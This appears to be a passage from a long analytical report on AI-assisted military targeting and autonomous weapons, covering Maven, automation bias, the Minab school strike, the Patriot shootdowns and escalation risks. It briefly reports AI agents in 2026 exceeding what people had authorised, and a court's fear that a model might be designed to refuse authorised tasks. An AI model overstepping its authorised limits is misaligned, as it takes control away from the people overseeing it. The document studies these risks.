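An army could hire more reviewers, but it may have bought the software partly to need fewer. The US military's Maven Smart System combines intelligence and helps staff identify targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the 18th Airborne Corps used it to match, with 20 people, the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. If the workload was similar, each person handled about a hundred times as much. Reviewers could also work more slowly, but *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* points out that armies bring in AI precisely because people would take a long time to form a complete picture. A reviewer who insisted on forming one anyway would lose much of the speed that the army wanted.

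### Automation bias

Even reviewers who have enough time may accept a machine's output without checking it adequately, a tendency known as automation bias. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment that looked for both among about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or to an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer.

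In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The experimenters said it came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and that this adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still undergoing it. They randomised these descriptions and whether the recommendation was correct. In a control condition, participants received no recommendation and could not change their answer.

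Participants switched their answers in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. When the advice came from an algorithm, the estimated probability of switching was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a modest background, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge become overconfident. Participants were more likely to switch when the picture was harder or when they had done badly in practice.

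However, switching is a good use of the advice when it replaces a wrong answer with a right one. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so many of them had little reason to prefer their own judgement. The experiment is therefore better evidence about who defers to software than about who defers too much.

Kahn and colleagues came closer to measuring excessive deference when they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the original experiment who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets followed wrong advice from the algorithm in 3.9% of all rounds, including those where the advice was correct, and the comparison group did so in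 9.0%. When the analysis covered only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as practice scores, the estimates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

Both groups reportedly rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, a figure that is probably too high. It would make algorithm aversion much more common than automation bias. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only rounds in which the algorithm contradicted the participant, but the number of trials in their results is about what they would get by counting every easier round with AI advice. If they did count all those rounds, many of the people who "rejected" correct advice already had the right answer.

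Aversion to automation can still kill people. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say that its combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. By contrast, deference to automated settings contributed to the Patriot missile system's fatal errors in 2003.

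It is hard to say whether real targeting staff would do better or worse than the cadets. They have colleagues, more training and a much stronger reason to be careful. But participants in the experiment answered before they saw the algorithm's answer, whereas an officer reviewing a proposed target sees the software's answer first. The participants also did only ten rounds, while an officer may review hundreds of targets in a week.

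The software's accuracy also matters. The experimenters made the advice wrong at random, so it was often wrong, while good software is wrong only occasionally. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. As software improves, its users may therefore become worse at catching its remaining mistakes. The total number of mistakes could still fall, but an army cannot assume that its reviewers will catch errors at the same rate as when the software was new.

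Unlike the comparable public sample, the cadets paid attention to how much testing the adviser had supposedly undergone. They switched in 8.5% of cases when told the testing was extensive and in 4.6% when told it was incomplete. This is sensible if the description is true, but if commanders oversell a system, officers who trust such descriptions will be misled too. Kahn and colleagues similarly note that standard procedures could instruct staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Training individual officers would not fix that problem.

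### Loss of skill and gradual delegation

Analysts who mostly approve software's proposals may lose the ability to build a case for a target themselves. The evidence is indirect. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people who got every practice round wrong switched their answers more than 25% of the time when an algorithm advised them, against 18% for people with perfect scores. Analysts whose skills decline would probably defer more, and then get even less practice. But the experiment compared different people at one time and did not follow anyone as their skills faded. Software might instead improve analysts' skills by leaving them more time for hard cases.

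Control can also shrink through a series of reasonable steps. An army might first let software sort images, then rank the targets, recommend a weapon for each and draft the legal justification. An officer still approves the result, so no single step seems to hand over the decision. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), Maven already classifies targets, recommends weapons and produces strike packages, and it uses Anthropic's model Claude to rank targets and draft legal justifications. Pentagon data indicate that Maven identifies objects correctly only about 60% of the time.

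A targeting system's outputs can all depend on the same record. If a database wrongly lists a building as a barracks, the software may rank it as a barracks, choose a weapon suited to a barracks and produce a legal justification for attacking a barracks. The officer sees four pieces of information that agree because they all come from the same record. Before such software was used, four people might have done this work, and any of them might have caught the error, for example by noticing a playground.

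Delegation can then move from single shots to whole operations. A commander who spends an hour reviewing a plan with 300 strikes has an average of 12 seconds for each. The commander may understand the purpose of the operation but know almost nothing about a given building on the list.

### Lavender

The best-known allegation that human approval has become a formality concerns Lavender, an AI decision-support system that Israel has used in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine reported that Lavender had marked tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told the magazine that they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike. The Israeli military replied that it did not use AI to identify terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to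 examine each target independently.

Kahn and colleagues do not fully accept either account. They describe Lavender as a system that Israel used to generate targeting recommendations and search databases of suspected combatants, which is a larger role than the Israeli reply suggests. But they call the claim that operators had only seconds to decide "likely incorrect". Citing a Washington Post investigation from December 2024, they argue that the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence commanders required before a strike under Israel's rules of engagement.

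The disagreement matters because the two versions describe different failures. If officers had 20 seconds, they could hardly have checked anything, and tracking depended almost entirely on the software. If commanders deliberately chose a low standard of confidence, people were in control and the complaint is about their choice. Such a choice can affect the outcome more than all the individual approvals that follow. For example, a hypothetical commander who accepts 10,000 names, each with a 90% chance of being correct, should expect 1,000 of them to be wrong.

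### AI targeting support in the Iran war

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 provides better evidence, though much of it comes from anonymous officials. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Maven generated hundreds of strike coordinates in that time, according to a Washington Post report that Military Times cites. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign as head of US Central Command, said that AI helped staff process huge amounts of information but that humans made the final decisions on what to attack and when.

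Planners can prepare targets long before a war, so a thousand strikes in a day do not imply a thousand reviews that day. There is also no public figure for how many people reviewed the targets. The 14.4 minutes in the earlier example is therefore not an estimate for Iran.

On the first day, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon opened an investigation in March but had not published its report by mid-October, and officials were planning to hold it until after the November elections. Bloomberg reported that investigators had found that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI contributed to the strike.

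Those reported findings do not show that AI chose the school. The site had once been part of an Iranian military compound, and the US military's targeting database still listed it that way. An intelligence analyst reportedly noticed some of the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to that database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* summarises Bloomberg's reporting, in which officials said that the order for an overwhelming opening assault then shortened the time available to finalise targets, and also mentioned cuts to the staff who work on protecting civilians.

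Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, which seems to be how they over-relied on it. Palantir, which makes Maven, said it was "not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. If both accounts are accurate, staff relied on a check that the company did not think it was providing. This closely resembles the case in which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say tracing fails. Tracking failed too, because the database would have listed the site as military whether or not children were studying there.

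Former military officials told Semafor in March that "humans — not AI" were to blame. People did supply the data and fail to update it, and an officer with an old paper map could have made the same mistake. But the use of AI may still have contributed, because staff who think software has checked a map may be less likely to check it themselves. The investigation's full report may show how much this mattered.

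More automation might also have prevented the attack. The school had its own website, and NDTV reports that some targeting experts want software to compare proposed targets with public sources such as Google Maps and refer anomalies to a person. After the strike, Palantir built tools to recheck the underlying intelligence for inconsistencies that human reviewers might have missed. Such tools could improve control if staff know exactly what the software checks, but otherwise future reviewers may assume that it checks everything.

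### The Pentagon's April 2026 targeting doctrine

The Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine in April, a few weeks after it announced the Minab investigation, but did not publish it. The Joint Staff told Bloomberg that the changes came from a multiyear process, so they may have little to do with Iran. In a new chapter on the future, the Pentagon looks beyond AI that starts actions while people monitor it, and writes that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

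This sentence forecasts what may happen and does not order anyone to build such a system. The argument behind it resembles Robert Work's worry that a rival's faster machines could force America to delegate decisions to machines too. That argument is plausible for defence against missiles or a drone swarm, but much weaker for attacks on buildings, which will still be there after another hour of checking. An attacker can have good reasons to hit many buildings quickly, such as surprise, but the attacker then chooses the deadline. At Minab, the reported time pressure came from an American order, not from the speed of an Iranian machine.

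The Pentagon also expects AI to "increase the tempo of operations". If that adds to the arms race in speed that Scharre describes, the Pentagon will have helped create the conditions it gives as a reason for removing people.

In its doctrine, the Pentagon warns forces against over-relying on AI output without human oversight and describes automation as no replacement for human thinking. It acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. Commanders remain responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks, whatever tools they use. Holding them responsible satisfies the tracing condition only if they also understand the tools.

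The Pentagon official who assured Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions was responding to questions about this doctrine. The official added that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". This does not contradict the doctrine, because the official was describing the present and the chapter concerns the future. But it doesn't rule out full autonomy later, and the official did not explain which decisions count as critical, how long the human has to decide, or what the human can see. A human made the final decision at Minab, according to Cooper's account of how the campaign worked.

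### Whether control can come earlier

Some people think the concern with final approval is misplaced, because people control a weapon through its design, the rules for its use and the choice of mission, and a click at the last second may add nothing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a version of this argument by Roorda, who thinks commanders can keep control of autonomous weapons by following NATO's existing targeting procedures. Roorda argues that commanders who follow the procedures properly will use a weapon only where it will behave as they intend, and that the blame traces back to them if they do not follow the procedures. Peter Asaro disagrees and wants a human to decide on each attack close to the time it happens.

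Roorda is right that control does not require being nearby or acting last. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, explain that someone can lose control at a lower level and keep it at a higher one. The operator facing 30 drones cannot judge each of them but can still decide whether, where and for how long the defences operate automatically. If those limits are tight and nothing else is flying, two-second approvals would only add delay.

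Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree in principle but doubt that current procedures are enough. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who lists what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon, including whether it can comply with the law in the place where it would be used, whether staff could deactivate it immediately, and whether an enemy could tamper with its software. A general could be required to assess all this and still be unable to do so.

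Early control also depends on conditions staying close to what the planners expected. A target that was lawful when the commander approved the attack may no longer be lawful when the weapon arrives, as with the ICRC's requisitioned vehicle. Unless the weapon can detect the change and abort the attack, someone has to keep watching the target. A late approval is useful when the approver has newer or better information than the planner, enough time to consider it and the power to stop the attack.

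Minab is a difficult case for both sides. The mistake entered the process years before the strike, at the stage where Roorda's procedures are supposed to provide control. A reviewer with a recent image and a few spare minutes might have seen the playground and the separate entrances. Yet if Cooper's general description holds for this strike, a human did make the final decision, and the school was still hit. Asaro's requirement would have helped only if the person deciding had looked at the site and not just the record.

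A final approval that adds no scrutiny can be worse than having no approval step. Planners may accept a doubtful target because they expect a reviewer to catch any mistake, while the reviewer approves it because he assumes the planners have checked it. If the attack goes wrong, investigators may then blame the reviewer, even though he had only two seconds to decide.

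## Accidents and unpredictable failure

An approver who has two seconds per target will miss most of a weapon's mistakes. A state that hurries or removes its approvers therefore needs to know how many mistakes the weapon will make, and one prudential argument for caution is that it cannot know this. War presents conditions that testing did not cover, and software that learned from examples can fail in them without warning. Every copy of the software has the same weakness, so many weapons may fail together. The failure may therefore be very large and may kill the state's own soldiers.

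In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) supposes that an autonomous weapon works properly under most conditions. He grants that it might fail less often than a weapon under human control, but still considers it more dangerous, because risk depends on how much harm a failure does as well as how likely it is.

He compares four weapons that attack radars, two of them hypothetical, and supposes that all four have the same flaw, which makes them mistake some friendly radars for enemy ones.

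| Weapon | How it attacks | What the flaw could cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HARM, a homing missile | Flies for about four and a half minutes toward a radar the crew has chosen | One wrong hit, after which the crew can stop firing |
| Harpy, a loitering munition | Searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours | One wrong hit for each Harpy already in the air |
| Drone that asks permission | Sends an image to a controller before each shot | One wrong hit, or none if the controller spots the mistake |
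| Drone that does not ask | Searches and fires by itself | Wrong hits until it runs out of missiles |

Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a weapon could do before someone stops it. A bigger warhead, more ammunition, a longer range or a slower human response all increase it. He thinks armed forces should add up the damage potential of every weapon of the same type in operation, because they would all share any flaw.

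### Conditions that nobody tested

When eight American F-22 fighters first deployed to the Pacific, all their onboard computers shut down as they crossed the International Date Line. The engineers knew about the date line, but their tests had not revealed what the software would do there. Scharre uses the case to show that a system can fail because of something foreseeable. The case also shows that identical systems can fail simultaneously, as all eight aircraft did.

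Nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every combination of circumstances. If 30 features of a battlefield, such as rain, smoke or a nearby radar, can each be present or absent, there are more than a billion combinations. Testers have to pick a sample, which may not resemble the conditions of an actual war.

Neural networks add a further difficulty because engineers train them on large numbers of examples instead of writing their rules, and may be unable to tell which patterns a network has picked up. Scharre describes a 2015 experiment on networks that generally recognised objects about as well as people did, but also identified images that looked like static or wavy lines as animals, with more than 99.6% confidence. The experiment is too old to show much about how often a current system would fail, but it shows that a network can be badly wrong and very confident at the same time. An operator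 who steps in only when the software reports low confidence would miss such errors.

### Enemies who look for failures

In war, an enemy tries to make a system fail, a threat that operators of airliners and power stations don't normally face from the people they work with. Scharre lists hacking, spoofing (sending false data) and "behavioral hacking" (exploiting a machine's predictable behaviour). If a drone attacks whatever emits a certain radar signal, for example, an enemy could make it attack its owner's troops by hiding a cheap transmitter among them.

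Deception also changes what a test result means. Suppose testers find that a weapon overlooks one enemy tank in 10,000, always because the tank has a striped tarpaulin on its roof. That is an excellent result as long as striped tarpaulins are rare. If the enemy finds out, it will put one on every tank. The test measured how often the weapon fails by chance, which may be very different from how often it fails when someone tries to fool it.

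Soldiers fall for tricks too, but Scharre points out that they can ignore an order that makes no sense. A gun crew given the coordinates of its own base will probably assume the order is a mistake. Programmers could give an autonomous weapon a rule against shelling its own base, but they would have to think of every such rule in advance, and the enemy would look for any they missed.

### Perrow's normal accidents

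The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will eventually have serious accidents, however hard people try to prevent them. Complexity means that a system's parts can affect each other in ways nobody expected, and tight coupling means that one failure leads quickly to the next, leaving people little time to intervene. Perrow called the results "normal accidents" because such systems are bound to produce them, not because they are frequent.

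His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, so their water could not reach the reactor. A repair tag covered the light that would have alerted the operators. As pressure rose, a relief valve opened to let off steam and then stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the one stuck open.

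Each fault was minor and easy to prevent, but nobody had foreseen the combination. Adding safety devices is not a complete solution, because each one, including the relief valve, is another part that can interact with the rest.

A weapon is tightly coupled if a false identification leads straight to a launch. In Scharre's view, requiring a person to approve each launch loosens the coupling, because one mistake no longer leads automatically to the next. But Perrow's theory predicts only that accidents will happen sooner or later, which could mean every week or once a century. A state deciding whether to field a weapon needs to know how often to expect them.

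### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the Patriot, an American air-defence system, shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. The Patriot was used to shoot down ballistic missiles, and crews could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry, is the fullest public account of the first shootdown. On the night of 22–23 March, a British Tornado began to descend as it returned to its base in Kuwait. The Patriot's computer compared its flight path with the criteria for an anti-radiation missile. Programmers had based these on many types of missile from around the world, so the criteria were very broad, and the Tornado met them. The Patriot crew's screen showed a missile coming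 directly at them.

The battery then sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, an electronic signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado did not answer in the encrypted mode, probably because its IFF equipment had lost power, and the cockpit instruments may not have shown the fault. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted mode, but the battery did not have the codes for it. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and had poor information about the airspace.

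The crew had about a minute to decide. They had learned in training to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they fired, killing both men on board the aircraft. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified it as its flight path changed.

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed the rules. The British minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame". This fits Perrow's theory well. An answer from the Tornado's IFF would have prevented the shootdown, whatever else had gone wrong.

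Two accounts exist of the second shootdown, which killed a US Navy pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, near Karbala on 2 April. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports US Central Command's findings. One Patriot battery mistook White's F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and alerted a command centre, which also recorded it as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it. Each report reinforced the others, and the command centre ordered two missiles to be launched.

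Scharre instead writes that the Patriot displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. Since the first shootdown, crews had kept their systems on standby to prevent automatic firing. When the operator switched the system to "ready", it was in an automatic mode and fired immediately. The Patriot's missile may then have found the F/A-18 with its own seeker.

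The accounts differ on whether anyone ordered the launch, which matters a good deal for an argument about autonomy. But in both, the people involved mistakenly believed there was a missile.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, identified three wider problems. First, IFF "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. Second, air-defence systems did not share information well, so a battery could be "very much alone". CNA (2017), a research organisation that works for the US military, warned that such problems could be even more significant for autonomous systems. Third, the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, not a sky full of friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more control.

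The Patriot case strongly supports Perrow's theory but gives weaker support to other parts of the argument from accidents. The inquiries blamed broad criteria and faulty equipment, not a neural network that had learned the wrong pattern. No enemy deceived the system, and a person approved the shot at the Tornado. Scharre replies that people at least stopped the failures from spreading, and that a Patriot nobody could switch off might have shot down many more aircraft. His reply seems right about the Tornado, since other aircraft could have had faulty IFF and met the same broad criteria.

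The Patriot system also did its main job. Its crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight successes and one probable success.

### Rare targets and false alarms

Even a very accurate system can produce mostly false alarms if real targets are rare. Suppose that 1 object in 200 is a valid target, and that a classifier correctly identifies 99% of targets and 99% of non-targets. Among 20,000 objects, it would flag 99 of the 100 targets, but also 199 of the 19,900 other objects. A commander who relied on the 99% figure and attacked all 298 flagged objects would hit the wrong thing about two times out of three.

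For nine out of ten identifications to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only 11 of the 19,900 other objects, or about 1 in 1,800. The commander could also use the original classifier where targets are more common. If half of the 20,000 objects were targets, it would make 9,900 true identifications and only 100 false ones. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless the commander also knows how common targets are.

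For Patriot crews, missiles were much rarer than 1 in 200. The Defense Science Board counted nine missile engagements amid 41,000 coalition flights, or more than 4,000 flights for each missile. If crews had shot at 1% of those flights, they would have attacked friendly aircraft 410 times. They shot down two, or about one for every 20,000 flights. Yet Scharre notes that these two made up 18% of the Patriot's 11 engagements, a rate that Army investigators called "unacceptable".

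A second check can remove most false alarms if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. A second classifier that is also right 99% of the time would then reject all but about two of the 199 false identifications and keep 98 of the 99 true ones. But a copy of the first classifier looking at the same data will approve all 199. Staff may still be reassured by the agreement, as they were near Karbala when the second battery seemed to confirm the first.

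### A thousand identical machines

Suppose each of 1,000 soldiers has a 1% chance each day of firing on a friendly vehicle by mistake, and that their mistakes are independent. On an average day about ten will do so, and the chance that more than 20 will is below 1 in 500.

If 1,000 identical machines replace the soldiers, and there is a 1% chance each day that they all make the mistake together, the average is still ten errors a day. But nothing goes wrong on 99 days out of 100, and on the other day all 1,000 machines fire on friendly vehicles.

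An army may be able to withstand ten such mistakes a day, but 1,000 in one day could make it lose the battle. For a state concerned with its own security, the machines are therefore much more dangerous than their average number of mistakes suggests. If the victims were civilians, it is less clear that the timing of the mistakes would matter morally, because the same number of people would die over time.

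The machines' record would also be misleading. Officers would see the soldiers' mistakes almost immediately, but the machines would have a 60% chance of getting through their first 50 days without a mistake. A government could take this as proof that the weapons were safe and buy more of them. In the earlier model of two states deciding whether to race, that government would underestimate C, the expected harm from accidents and escalation.

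Both examples are extreme. Real soldiers share training, maps and orders, so their mistakes are not fully independent. The Patriot crews, for example, had all learned to trust the system. Machines in different places also receive different data, so a flaw may affect only a few of them at a time. Once engineers find a flaw in software, they can correct every copy much faster than an army can retrain 1,000 soldiers. An army could reduce the danger by buying software from several suppliers or by sending machines out in small batches, though it would lose some of the savings from mass production.

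### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In February 2026 Anthropic cited unreliability as a reason to restrict its own model, Claude. The company objected to the model's use for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's technology, and the government was threatening to cancel its contract. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 26 February that the company "cannot in good conscience accede" to the demand.

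In its statement, Anthropic accepted that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but said that today's most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to run them. It said it would not knowingly supply a product that endangered American soldiers and civilians. It had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

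The Pentagon kept to its demand and designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in work for the department. In a separate case that summer, a federal judge in California had found that the Pentagon illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. Anthropic said after the September ruling that it was considering further review.

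The majority of the appeals court held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the department considered authorised. The judges saw no reason to doubt the company's good intentions but thought the law depended on its actions rather than its motives. The court did not decide whether Claude is reliable enough for weapons, but the Pentagon's fear is itself a practical concern about reliability, since an army cannot depend on a weapon that its supplier might restrict.

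Anthropic's judgement deserves some weight because the company knows its models well and took a commercial risk by criticising them, but a published failure rate would be stronger evidence. Anthropic also objected only to fully autonomous weapons, not to decision support such as the use of Claude in Maven.

In several cases in 2026, AI agents also went beyond what people had authorised. These cases are only indirect evidence about weapons, because the agents were general-purpose models with many tools and open-ended tasks. A program that only recognises tanks cannot search for a way around its instructions. The cases would become more relevant if armies put general-purpose models in charge of weapons.

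### Human error, testing and narrower software

People make terrible mistakes with weapons too. *Meaning-less Human Control* examines the Patriot shootdowns alongside three airliners that air-defence crews shot down: Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in 2020. Having people involved does not prevent disaster. If a machine made fewer mistakes, and did not make them all at once, a state would have a prudential reason to prefer it.

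Scharre recommends combining people and machines rather than choosing between them, as the US military does with C-RAM, which shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. The system automatically marks off areas around friendly aircraft where it must not fire, and a person then checks each target. With both safeguards in place, a failure of one is less likely to cause an accident.

A person can also notice something that nobody planned for. In April 1999, the crew of an American F-15E were guiding a weapon toward a suspected radar in Serbia. With 12 seconds left, the picture became clearer and they saw what looked like a church steeple. Three seconds before impact, the weapons officer steered the weapon into an empty field. The crew could do this because they had a good picture and a few seconds to act on it. Scharre acknowledges that people contribute less when time is short. In chess,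 a human working with a computer could beat a computer alone, but not in games where a player has only 30 to 60 seconds per move.

Supporters of autonomy can also reply that testing shows where a weapon is safe, so commanders can use it only there. This is a good reply for weapons with simple tasks in simple surroundings, like a ship's gun that fires at missiles over open sea, but it is less convincing when the acceptable error rate is very low. To be 95% sure that a weapon errs less than once in 10,000 encounters, testers would need about 30,000 encounters without an error, under conditions like those of the war. A weapon that erred once in 10,000 encounters would still make about 200 errors in two million, and the Defense Science Board thought that Patriot batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times.

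Armed forces also have to act on what testing reveals. Exercises had exposed the weakness of IFF long before the Tornado crew died, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. The US Navy did better with its submarines. It lost 16 outside combat between 1915 and 1963, then introduced a strict safety programme called SUBSAFE. By 2003 it had lost only one more, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. Scharre doubts that every service in every country could match this, and notes that Soviet and Russian submarines have had far more accidents.

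Limits on ammunition, range and the number of weapons in use are more dependable than test results in that they reduce the harm from a failure even if the testers never imagined it. But they also make the weapon less useful, so a state in a race will be tempted to loosen them.

Much weapon software is far narrower than a model like Claude. A program that recognises one type of radar has few ways to go wrong, and engineers can test it more thoroughly. Anthropic's warning about general-purpose models does not show that such a program is unreliable. But narrow software can still fail badly, and it may be unable to detect its mistake. Scharre notes that the Patriot had no means of recognising that it had hit a friendly aircraft. A more sophisticated system might take more of the circumstances into account, but its users would find its behaviour harder to predict.

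## Escalation at machine speed

Weapons can also start a war without malfunctioning. If two rivals' weapons react to each other faster than people can follow, they may turn a standoff into a battle even though each does exactly what its programmers intended. More testing by either side might not prevent this, because neither can test the other's software.

Crisis stability means that neither side in a crisis gains by striking first or quickly. Without it, leaders who would rather not fight may attack anyway because waiting looks more dangerous. Inadvertent escalation happens when a conflict grows beyond what the leaders on either side intended. For example, a patrol boat's crew might mistake a drone for a missile and shoot it down, and the drone's owner might then fire on the boat.

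Weapons that make the first blow more damaging weaken crisis stability and can cause a war even if neither side's aims have changed. Suppose a leader expects to lose 30 ships if she attacks first, 100 if the enemy attacks first, and none if both sides wait. She expects to lose fewer ships by attacking if she thinks the enemy is more than 30% likely to attack. If the enemy's first blow would sink only 40 ships, that threshold rises to 75%. Each leader also knows that the other is making the same calculation, which gives both a reason to expect an attack.

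### Altmann and Sauer's argument

Altmann and Sauer (2017) argue in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* that autonomous weapons would make crises less stable and inadvertent escalation more likely. They start from the advantage of speed, which gives each side a reason to let software decide when to shoot.

Next, they imagine a severe political crisis in which both sides have deployed swarms of drones close to each other. The software has a fraction of a second to evade or counterattack when it detects signs of an attack, because a swarm that waits may be destroyed before it can fire. Some of those signs will be false. The software might mistake a glint of sunlight for a rocket's flame, or a sudden turn for the start of an attack.

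They add that nobody can test how the two swarms will interact. An army can run its software against a simulated enemy, but the real enemy keeps its software secret and may change it the night before a battle.

Finally, swarms favour the attacker. They put no soldiers at risk, they can be cheap, and they can arrive from many directions at once, which makes them hard to stop. Altmann and Sauer think this creates a strong incentive to attack first. Like Klare, they worry that swarms could threaten nuclear-armed submarines, and also the antennas and sensors that nuclear forces depend on. Even if such an attack would probably fail, the possibility would make nuclear-armed rivals more nervous.

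The claim about testing is the strongest part of this argument. The claim that software must be free to counterattack is weaker, since a state could program its drones to scatter and call for instructions. It would lose some drones, but it could tolerate the loss if they are as cheap and disposable as Altmann and Sauer expect. Their claim is more convincing when the swarm threatens something a state cannot easily replace, such as an aircraft carrier, or when the first exchange might decide the battle.

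Altmann and Sauer limit their argument to rivals that both have autonomous weapons, because an enemy without them has no software to set off the chain of reactions. The war in Ukraine is a poor test of the argument because the two armies were already at war and pilots still choose most of the targets.

### How two harmless rules can run away

Commercial software has already produced runaway interactions. In April 2011 the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon rose to $23.7 million, a case that Altmann and Sauer cite. Michael Eisen, a biologist who tracked the price, worked out that two sellers' programs were each setting a price based on the other's. One seller charged 0.9983 times the other's price, presumably to be slightly cheaper, while the second charged 1.270589 times the first's. Eisen guessed that the second seller did not own the book and planned to buy the first seller's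 copy if a customer ordered it.

Each rule makes sense alone, but together they raised the price by about 27% every time both programs updated, because 0.9983 × 1.270589 is about 1.268. A book that started at $100 would cost more than $23 million after 52 rounds. If the second seller had charged 0.1% more than the first, the product of the two multipliers would have been slightly below 1, and the price would have drifted down. Neither seller could have found the fault by checking only their own program, because it came from the combination of the two rules.

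Suppose two navies program their drones to return fire. One navy wants to calm things down, so its drones answer with 0.9 times as many shots as they receive. The other wants to deter attacks, so its drones answer with 1.3 times as many. Each side's fire therefore grows by a factor of 1.17 (0.9 × 1.3) every round. If one side accidentally fires ten shots, it will be firing more than 1,100 per round after 30 rounds. If officers took a day to authorise each round, this would take a month and someone would probably stop it, but at two seconds per round it would take only a minute.

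No competent navy would use such crude rules, and real drones run out of ammunition. The two booksellers also made an avoidable mistake by setting no maximum price. Their case shows that two sensible rules can set off a runaway interaction, but we can learn little from it about how likely this is with carefully designed weapons.

In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes and then largely recovered. In a joint report that year, the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission traced the crash partly to one firm's program for selling stock-index futures. The program set its selling speed by recent trading volume and ignored the price. High-frequency traders bought the contracts and rapidly resold them to each other, which increased the volume, so the program sold faster.

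The exchange where these futures traded had an automatic circuit breaker, which paused trading in them for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and began to recover. So a circuit breaker can work without giving people time to deliberate. This one worked because it stopped every trader at once, and because buyers stood to profit from returning to a market where prices were too low. Exchanges also cancelled thousands of the most extreme trades afterwards, but an attack that sinks a ship can't be undone.

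### A circuit breaker between enemies

Two enemies have no shared authority that can stop runaway escalation the way a stock exchange can halt trading, so they would need another way to interrupt it. During the Cold War, as Altmann and Sauer point out, bombers took hours to arrive and ballistic missiles took 10 to 30 minutes, which gave people time to double-check a warning. After the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, Washington and Moscow also set up a hotline. A hotline is little use in a battle that lasts a minute, although it could help leaders prevent another.

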